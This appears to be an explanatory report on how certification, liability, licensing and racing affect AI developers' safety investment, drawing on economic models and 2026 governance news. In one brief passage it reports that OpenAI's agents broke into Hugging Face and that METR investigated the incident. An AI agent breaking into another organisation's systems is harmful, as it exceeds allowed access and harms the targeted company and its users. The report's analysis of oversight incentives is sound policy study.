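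Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using individual models as the unit of regulation because developers update them almost weekly, so it is unclear which version a certificate covers. He proposes that private bodies certify the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Government would authorise and supervise these bodies, and several would compete. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse of a model.

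Protection from lawsuits would persuade developers to take part, but it would also remove an existing reason to invest in safety. Suppose a developer does 100 staff-weeks of work against misuse because it fears lawsuits, and a certifier requires only 80. Once certified, the developer could cut 20 staff-weeks if lawsuits were its only motive. If the certifier required 120, the work would increase. Ball's scheme would therefore increase work against misuse only if the certifier required more than developers would have done for fear of lawsuits.

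Ball expects certification to reduce the effort that some safety work takes. His examples of what a certifier might ask for include research on alignment, resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. He notes that most of these tasks need technical research and compete for limited computing power, so developers could save effort by sharing what they learn. Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to share directly, but a certifier could pass the information between them.

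### Who chooses and pays the certifier?

Under most of these schemes, developers would choose the organisation that certifies them and pay its fees. AI Frontiers argues that this gives certifiers a financial reason to be lenient, since a strict certifier may lose customers to a more lenient one. The same concern already applies to evaluations that don't involve a certificate. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will want to keep working with them.

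Free access can create a similar dependence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of model access, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

Advocates of private verification reply that government is poorly placed to write the rules because private bodies know the technology better and can update their standards faster. They add that the government can withdraw approval from a lenient certifier. AI Frontiers traces this idea to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who later advised on California's November report. Withdrawing approval works only if the government can tell that a certifier has been lenient, which may be hard before something goes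 wrong.

California's register addresses more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still hopes to be hired again.

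The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. Auditors would then have much less incentive to please the company, even if it still paid them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change, along with payment from a central fund. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). An Effective Altruism Forum post by Mark suggests a body funded by the industry but supervised by government, like those that oversee American stockbrokers. This would end the competition among certifiers, but developers would have votes on the rules because the board would include every member company as well as independent directors.

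AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger could lose its own money. Insurance works best for accidents common enough to price. Insurers have little data on AI catastrophes and no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the policy limit.

Who pays for a certificate also affects how much other safety work it displaces. A lenient certifier might accept documents that the developer can produce quickly, which would leave researchers free for exploratory work but may do little to improve safety. A strict certifier would take up more of their time but would be more likely to find a weakness that needs repair.

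### Is there direct evidence that certificates moved staff or money?

No published study seems to measure whether preparing for a certificate changed the staff, computing power or money that an AI developer gave to other safety work. No leading developer seems to have reported an increase or a decrease either. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's own safety policy comes closest to such a report.

The $400,000 of model access that METR used is one of the few published costs of any outside examination. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 12 minutes in the first half of 2026, which suggests that computing power was not the main burden. The $400,000 leaves out METR's staff and the time that OpenAI's employees spent on the investigation. Work inside a large training run could also need far more computing power than a later review of what agents did.

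The approvals that developers have held longest mostly concern data security and general management, so they are the least useful evidence on whether certification crowds out safety investment. The schemes that would require more work from safety researchers are very recent or have not yet begun. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors date from November 2026, and California's first verification organisations can't start work under the new law until the state designates them.

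## Why might rewarding a certificate draw effort away from other safety work?

If outsiders reward only the certificate, a developer can end up doing less of the other safety work that competes with certification for people, computing power or time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. Paying for measured results makes the worker try harder, but also shifts the worker's attention towards the tasks that earn the pay.

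The main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

### Why paying no bonus can be best

In the main version of the model, the worker has no preference between tasks and enjoys some work for its own sake. The worker therefore puts in some effort even for a fixed wage, and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. If the employer offers a bonus for one task, every hour earns more on that task, so the worker abandons the other. If the abandoned task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus, however well it can measure the rewarded task.

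Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though renovations often run late. Homeowners can easily check the completion date but not the care that went into the work, so a reward for speed would lead builders to take less care. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, because the work is more standardised and the buyers are better at checking its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that home renovation plans also change a lot, which would make rewards for punctuality hard to enforce.

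If customers reward a developer for a certificate but can't see the rest of its safety work, the developer may shift effort from that work to earning the certificate. A model's launch date can create the same problem within the developer, because everyone can see whether a team met the date, but few people can judge how thoroughly the team looked for unknown failures.

### An example with two kinds of safety work

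Unlike the worker in that model, a developer gains something from unmeasured safety work even if nobody rewards it, because hidden failures can embarrass the company and drive customers away. A small example can include this motive. Let *a* be the amount of measured safety work, *u* the amount of unmeasured safety work, and *b* what outsiders pay for each unit of measured work. The developer's payoff is

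b·a + 2√u − (a + u)²/2

The middle term is the developer's own gain from unmeasured work, which grows more slowly as the developer does more of it. The last term is the cost, which depends on the total amount of work, so doing more of either kind raises the cost of the next unit of both.

The developer adds each kind of work until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. The next unit of either kind costs a + u, where a is the amount of measured work and u is the amount of unmeasured work. The next unit of measured work brings in b, and the next unit of unmeasured work brings in 1/√u. If b is 1, the developer does 1 unit of unmeasured work and no measured work. If b rises to 2, total work rises to 2 units, but unmeasured work falls to 0.25 units, the level at which its next unit also brings in 2. The other 1.75 units are measured work.

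Total safety work doubles, but unmeasured work falls by three quarters. The developer does 1.75 more units of measured work and 0.75 fewer units of unmeasured work, so the model becomes safer only if a unit of measured work improves safety more than 3/7 (about 43 per cent) as much as a unit of unmeasured work.

| Reward (b) | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Safety if a measured unit is worth half an unmeasured one | Safety if it is worth a quarter |
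|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 0.83 |

A small reward can do more harm than a large one. If a unit of measured work adds half as much safety as a unit of unmeasured work, safety first falls as the reward rises above 1, and it does not recover until the reward reaches about 1.6. When the reward is just above 1, the developer cuts about two units of unmeasured work for every three units of measured work it adds. At higher rewards, little unmeasured work is left to cut, so most of the new measured work adds to total effort.

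In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, an employer's best bonus for teaching basic skills falls as that work competes more closely with other teaching for the teacher's effort. But no single employer sets the reward for an AI certificate. The reward depends on how many customers ask for a certificate and how much business they bring, and none of those customers is responsible for the developer's safety work as a whole.

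### Separate budgets and shared tools

In the example, measured work displaces unmeasured work only because the two share a cost. If each had its own cost instead, a²/2 for measured work and u²/2 for unmeasured work, raising the reward from 1 to 2 would raise measured work from 1 to 2 and leave unmeasured work at 1. Preparing for a data-security audit may be close to this second case, because compliance staff do most of the preparation and it needs little research compute.

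If measured and unmeasured work make each other easier, raising the reward increases both. For example, a developer might build a test environment for a certifier, which its researchers could also use to look for failures that no standard covers. We can represent this saving by subtracting a·u/2 from the separate costs. Raising the reward from 1 to 2 then increases unmeasured work from about 1.7 to 2.2 and measured work from about 1.8 to 3.1.

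The certificate's requirements determine which of these cases fits an AI developer. A certificate that requires new tests of a model's behaviour will probably need the same researchers and chips as exploratory work, so the certificates that examine safety most directly may also displace the most exploratory work. But they are also the most likely to produce tools that researchers can reuse. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without records of who does the work.

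Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one worker's job and tasks that are hard to measure in another's. A developer could reward a certification team for passing audits and pay exploratory researchers a fixed salary. They also find that employers should restrict a worker's other activities most when the main work is hard to measure, and they assume that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit. This would favour exempting exploratory researchers from certificate work altogether over letting it take, say, a tenth of their time.

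Assigning exploratory work and certificate work to separate teams protects the exploratory work only if managers want to protect it. The exploratory researchers may have no reason to switch to certificate work, but both teams draw on the same budget. If customers reward the company only for the certificate, managers can move money from the exploratory team to the certificate team when they next set that budget.

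How much managers want to protect other safety work depends partly on what the company would lose from a hidden failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales revenue, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees have more to lose than hired managers if they neglect the restaurant to increase this month's sales, because the property is theirs. An AI developer is like a franchisee when a failure would make it lose customers. If a failure could harm millions of people who aren't its customers, the developer is closer to a hired manager, because it would bear only part of the loss.

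### Certificates with a single bar

Many certificates don't reward each unit of work. The company passes or fails, so the effect depends on where the bar is.

Suppose a developer gets a benefit of s from a safety level of s, at a cost of s²/2. Without a certificate, it chooses level 1, for a net benefit of 0.5. At level 2, its net benefit would be 0 before counting the value of a certificate. If a certificate requires level 2, the developer will seek it only if it is worth more than 0.5. A developer that seeks the certificate doubles its safety level but has no reason to go higher.

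The value the certificate needs for the developer to meet the bar rises quickly with the bar. It is 0.5 for a bar at 2, 2 for a bar at 3 and 4.5 for a bar at 4. If the certificate is worth less than that, the developer stays at 1, as if the certificate didn't exist. A bar below 1 also changes nothing, because the developer already meets it.

A certificate can also lower safety at a company that was already above its bar. Suppose customers used to pay the developer an extra 2 for each unit of safety they could see, so it chose level 3. If a certificate is introduced with a bar at level 2, and customers now look only at whether a company has it, the developer drops to level 2, or to level 1 if the certificate is worth less than 0.5. A weaker company that rises from level 1 to level 2 could offset the loss, so the effect on the industry depends on how many companies started above the bar.

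The result depends on customers who stop considering anything but the certificate. Large customers with their own experts might treat it as a minimum and keep asking for more, which would give the stronger developer a reason to stay at level 3. A second grade of certificate at level 3 would also give it a reason to stay there, if that grade were worth more than 1.5 on top of the first. If auditors sometimes made mistakes, developers would have a reason to aim slightly above the required level to reduce their risk of failing.

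Anthropic's safety framework had requirements like these bars, although no outsider certified them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that such policies were originally meant to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. That seems to have worked for bars within reach. He describes a loss of urgency at the more daunting levels, which is what we would expect from the example when a bar is too hard to clear.

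The example leaves out Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. GovAI notes that this incentive could have led to a misleading picture of the risk. A developer that avoids a threshold this way may end up knowing less about its models than one with no threshold.

Anthropic's revised policy puts more weight on goals that the company can partly achieve. It describes them as public, ambitious but achievable, and not hard commitments, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress openly. Partial progress can now earn some credit, which reduces the problem of a standard that is too high. But because Anthropic sets the goals and grades itself, outsiders have less reason to reward a good grade than a pass from an independent certifier.

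A certificate that sets a minimum only for measured work also reduces unmeasured work, as long as the two share a cost. In the earlier example, requiring 1.75 units of measured work would cut unmeasured work to 0.25, as doubling the reward did.

### Rules that apply to only one company

Safety work can also move between companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model an upstream developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety requirement on the downstream company alone can make the final product less safe.

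In the simplest version, a regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue. The upstream developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the downstream company can make it safer. Revenue equals the final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

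If the companies share revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5. If the regulator requires the downstream company to reach 0.49, the upstream developer knows that its partner must reach that level even without its help. The downstream company would pay about 0.240 to do all the work and receive 0.245 in revenue, so it would still go ahead. The upstream developer therefore does no safety work, and the final level falls to 0.49. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.4 would lower safety to 0.4.

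| Rule | Safety from upstream | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream floor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5, downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the two companies split revenue equally, safety floors between 0.375 and 0.5 lower safety. Below 0.375, the upstream developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5, the rule requires more than the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor lowers safety whenever both companies get part of the revenue. If the companies can renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49, safety still falls to 0.49. The upstream developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half the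 safety work, while the downstream company only breaks even.

Minimum safety requirements for both companies can make both better off. Without them, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so each does too little. Both would gain from an agreement to do more, but the downstream company, which moves last, would earn more by breaking it. A legal requirement makes the agreement enforceable. With floors of 0.5 and 1, final safety doubles and each company's payoff rises by a third.

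Stricter floors help the companies only up to a point. In this example, floors of 0.75 upstream and 1.5 downstream would give them the same payoffs as having no rule, and floors of 1 and 2 would reduce their payoffs to zero. Safety would still be higher than without a rule, as long as both companies stayed in business.

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies in their model invest in performance. In simulations where only the downstream company had to meet a minimum safety requirement, the upstream developer invested only in performance and left safety to its partner. This resembles a developer that concentrates on capabilities because its customers have to obtain the certificate.

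The EU's conformity assessments divide responsibility in roughly this way, because they fall on whoever sells the high-risk system. But the AI Act also puts separate duties on the upstream developers of general-purpose models. The theoretical model also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. In practice, a company that builds a recruitment tool can test it for unfair rankings, but it can't protect the developer's model files or check how the developer trained the model. The developer can't leave that work to its customers, so regulating the customers gives the developer little reason to do less of it.

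The upstream developer in the model also has only one kind of customer. A real developer sells the same AI system directly to the public and to many companies that face no floor. If it cut its safety work because recruitment companies had to make up the difference, it would risk losing its other customers.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents another economic model of the same supply chain and finds no such backfiring. It considers one AI provider and several competing companies that use the provider's AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, so they will pay more for safer AI, and the provider profits from safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes.

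In Tsoy's model, a rule has no effect if it requires less safety than the downstream companies would choose anyway. A stricter rule raises total safety and never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on shares before the upstream developer does its safety work, so the developer's share doesn't depend on how much work it leaves to its partner. Tsoy's provider does its safety work before it negotiates fees, so it can charge customers more if that work saves them from doing their own.

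Real contracts fall between these cases. Most customers choose an existing AI system and can compare it with others, as in Tsoy's model. A long contract that also covers future systems is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, because the price is already fixed when the developer decides how much safety work to do on the next version.

Tsoy's provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of what its safety work is worth to customers. Suppose the provider and its customers have equal bargaining power, customers pay a flat subscription and do some safety work of their own, and safety training carries over only moderately well to each customer's task (0.5 in the model). The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Requiring somewhat more from the provider would raise the industry's profit but not safety, because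 customers would cut their own safety work to match. Total safety would rise only if the rule required the provider alone to exceed the level that customers were already reaching. A much stricter rule could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes the provider has no rivals, so it is under no pressure to release first. The argument works best for errors that customers notice and that cost them money. A travel agency has a reason to pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but much less reason to pay for research into whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

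Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and a certificate could help them do so. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI companies whose customers often can't tell whether an answer was right, even after using it. Each company can offer a basic model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. The company with the reliable model can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some customers understand it.

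Suppose a customer gains 10 from the extra reliability and loses 2 from the slower service, and serving each customer costs the company 1 more. If 20 per cent of customers understand the certificate, customers on average see a benefit of 2, which the slower service cancels out, so the company can't recover its extra cost. The reliable model adds to the company's earnings only if more than 30 per cent understand the certificate, and the added earnings still have to cover the cost of developing and certifying the model.

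Zhang and colleagues call it a "quality trap" when both companies sell the basic model even though society would be better off if one sold the reliable model. Suppose half the customers in the example can already recognise reliability, more certification would not raise that share, and a customer's attachment to their usual provider has a value of 5. A company will then develop the reliable model only if development costs less than about 0.7 per customer in the market, although society would gain from one reliable provider at any cost up to about 3.9. Even if every customer recognised reliability, the company's limit would be only about 2.9, because it could not charge customers for the whole benefit.

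In this model, a certificate increases investment by making reliability visible to customers. Clearer standards help because more customers understand them. But if both companies offer the reliable product, neither pays for a certificate, because it would not set either of them apart. An AI developer in that position might still need one if government buyers required it. The model, which has not been peer reviewed, assumes that certificates are truthful and describe the quality that customers care about. A certificate for risk management or data security may be a poor guide to how often an AI system's answers are wrong.

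Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy, and Zhang and colleagues all treat safety or reliability as a single quantity, so a certificate in their models can't make a company replace one kind of safety work with another. In the example with two kinds of work, raising the reward for measured work cut unmeasured work from 1 to 0.25. A certificate that more customers understood would also raise that reward, so making certificates clearer could draw more effort away from unmeasured work if they covered only part of what makes a model safe.

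Liability for harm could offset some of that displacement, because it rewards preventing harm even through work outsiders can't see. If liability doubled the developer's own gain from unmeasured work while the reward for measured work rose from 1 to 2, the developer would do 1 unit of each, and no unmeasured work would be lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining certification with liability by giving certified companies some protection from liability. Like the protection from lawsuits in Ball's scheme, this would weaken a motive the developer already had, in this case for unmeasured work. Liability also has little effect on harms that courts can't trace to a developer, or that would cost more than the developer could pay.

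## Does racing to release first lower safety effort, and would a licence change that?

In most economic models of a race between AI developers, the pressure to finish first lowers safety effort. This result follows largely from the assumption that precautions use time or resources a developer could spend on getting ahead. A licence can reverse the incentive if only approved AI systems can earn money, but that depends on how often the reviewer catches careless work and how much a developer can gain without approval. These results are theoretical, and none of the models measures how much safety work real developers have cut.

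### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models build on it.

Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can overtake a more skilled rival by cutting safety if µ is small, but gains little by doing so if µ is large, because skill then decides most races.

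A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

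s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as skill becomes more important.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own skill, the least skilled teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins, but the smaller its lead, the more it has to cut safety to stay ahead. The table shows the probability of disaster calculated from the formulas with µ = 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

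| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. Adding teams usually raises the risk, with one exception. When µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the probability of disaster falls from about 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

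Later researchers disagree about whether knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. Countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Overall, risk in the model is lower when everyone's capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own.

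The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their safety level only once. They can't slow down after seeing a rival do so, or speed up after catching a rival breaking a promise.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

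Firms in the model keep racing above a critical market size, even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. This could also explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up, so supporting one can be in a company's own interest.

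In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A certificate that used up staff and chips without making models safer would work like a cut in each firm's resources. By the model's logic, it would delay AGI, but in a market with few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous.

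### When might developers slow down by themselves?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers might keep racing however large the possible catastrophe. For example, if a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, a developer faces the same risk whether it releases first or waits. Its choice then depends only on the prize for releasing first, not on the size of the catastrophe.

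Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting firms respond to each other. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

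Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs then determine how the firms can behave. The middle column uses the assumed values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
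| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The firm's future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit if it races too, and 0.340 times if it first lets the rival catch up, so it races. But if the two firms were level and both kept pace with safety, each would get 0.4. In this range, convincing each firm that the other would slow down could end the race, even without a penalty.

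Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up. The model is also of little use for studying safety budgets, because it assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm chooses.

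Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm releases a model, six months after developing it, and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before rivals see progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside developers, such as METR, could shorten this delay by reporting progress before release.

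Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest because the teams in their model could use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to cut. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to check that the rival is keeping to a slower pace. Which result applies to AI developers depends on whether they would respond to new information by slowing down together. If they wouldn't, telling each developer that the others were close behind could lead it to cut safety further.

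Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But competition can also make developers too slow, because a firm may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In that case, a company that releases second could be both safer and more profitable than if it had hurried.

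### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of a single laboratory to three competing ones. The laboratories start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a shared limit on research, set to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

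The laboratories go faster than this because arriving earlier makes each more likely to win a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. To separate the two reasons, Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total danger for a laboratory to accept the delay.

Gan assumes that a laboratory loses 0.25 per cent of the value of its future profits for each month it waits. The laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it would accept a month's delay if that lowered the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least 0.75 percentage points. At full speed, a month's delay lowers this hazard by 8.3 points. Each laboratory would therefore slow down a lot if there were no prize, and Gan concludes that the prize accounts for the rest of the racing.

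Removing the prize before making any other change closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the chance of catastrophe under racing and the chance under the common limit. Removing it would close less of the gap if each laboratory already had to count all the danger it adds, because every private gain from speed, including the prize, would then weigh only a third as much against the danger. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize's share is 69 per cent when it is removed first and 44 per cent on average.

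Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories choose to put half their computing power into capability research, so these percentages are not estimates of how real developers behave. The prize explains most of the haste partly because he assumed the haste and attributed to the prize whatever the other forces couldn't explain. If the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest would produce the assumed speed.

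In the model, more safety work helps much less than a slower race. Requiring every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75 to 53.6 per cent, still far above the 4.1 per cent under a slower race. Gan expects the White House Accord not to slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from being early, though the Accord's audits could lead to more safety work.

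Gan is also less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful developer can achieve. They expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's simulations, rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. How rivals respond depends on how the prize is structured, and a licence could change that structure for all of them at once.

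### How a licence changes the prize

The first company to develop a vaccine can't profit from it until the authorities approve it, whereas an AI developer can usually release its model and start earning without such approval. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, point out this difference when they discuss how to extend their race model. A licence for frontier models that worked like drug approval would apparently be new.

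In one model, developers who skip precautions save money and work faster, but risk a disaster in which they would lose everything. If skipping makes them 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better with precautions once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent. But they tend to skip precautions until the risk exceeds about 78 per cent, because between those figures each developer's interest conflicts with the group's.

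Punishing every developer that skips precautions can reduce this conflict, but it also slows work when the risk is below 33 per cent. Han and colleagues propose penalising only developers that break a promise to take precautions. In their simulations, the careful developers take precautions only if their rival has made the same promise, so refusing to promise gives a rival no head start. A voluntary certificate with penalties for cheating could work similarly. The 33 per cent figure includes only the developers' gains and losses, so precautions would be worthwhile at lower risks if a disaster would also harm the public.

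A small example with invented numbers shows what a licence adds. Two developers each choose to be fast or careful. The winner's prize is 10, and being careful costs 1, whether or not the developer wins. A fast developer that wins expects to lose 2 through accidents. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise, the fast one wins.

Without a licence, two careful developers each expect 4, which is half of 10, less 1 for the cost of care. If one switches to fast, it expects 8 and the careful one loses the 1 it spent on care. If both are fast, each expects half of 8, or 4. Each developer therefore does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both choose it. Each still expects 4, the same as if both had been careful, but anyone their accidents might harm is worse off.

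Now suppose a model needs a licence before it can earn the prize. The reviewer always approves careful applications and rejects each fast one with probability q. A rejected developer loses the market to a rival if the rival has approval. The table shows what a developer expects to earn.

| Chance of rejecting a fast application (q) | Careful, against a careful rival | Fast, against a careful rival | Careful, against a fast rival | Fast, against a fast rival |
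|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.75 |

Against a careful rival, a fast developer expects 8(1 − q), which is less than the 4 it would expect from being careful once q exceeds one half. Against a fast rival, a careful developer gets the market only if the reviewer rejects the rival, so it expects 10q − 1. Being fast against that rival would give it 4(1 − q²), so being careful is better once q exceeds about 0.43. When q is above one half, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. When q is between 0.43 and one half, if one developer is fast and the other careful, neither gains by switching.

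A licence keeps working as the prize grows, because it takes away the prize itself. If the prize were 100 and the other numbers stayed the same, q would still only have to exceed one half. Without a licence, a fast winner's expected accident losses would have to exceed 51, instead of 6, before being careful was the better choice even against a careful rival. Fines or lawsuits would have to cost much more to have the same effect.

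### Reviewers who miss careless work

The example works only if the reviewer can tell careful applications from fast ones. If it rejected both equally often, a developer facing a careful rival would never do better by being careful, whatever the rejection rate. Allowing resubmission also weakens the licence. If a developer could resubmit a rejected model once before its rival was ready, and each review were independent, the reviewer would have to reject about 71 per cent of fast applications each time to have the same effect as rejecting 50 per cent without resubmission.

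Private regulators need a reason to invest in catching careless work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that can release advanced systems only if a private regulator oversees them. Regulators choose whether to pay for good detection tools, and companies see that choice before deciding whether to be safe. Some companies are safe only if their regulator has paid for those tools.

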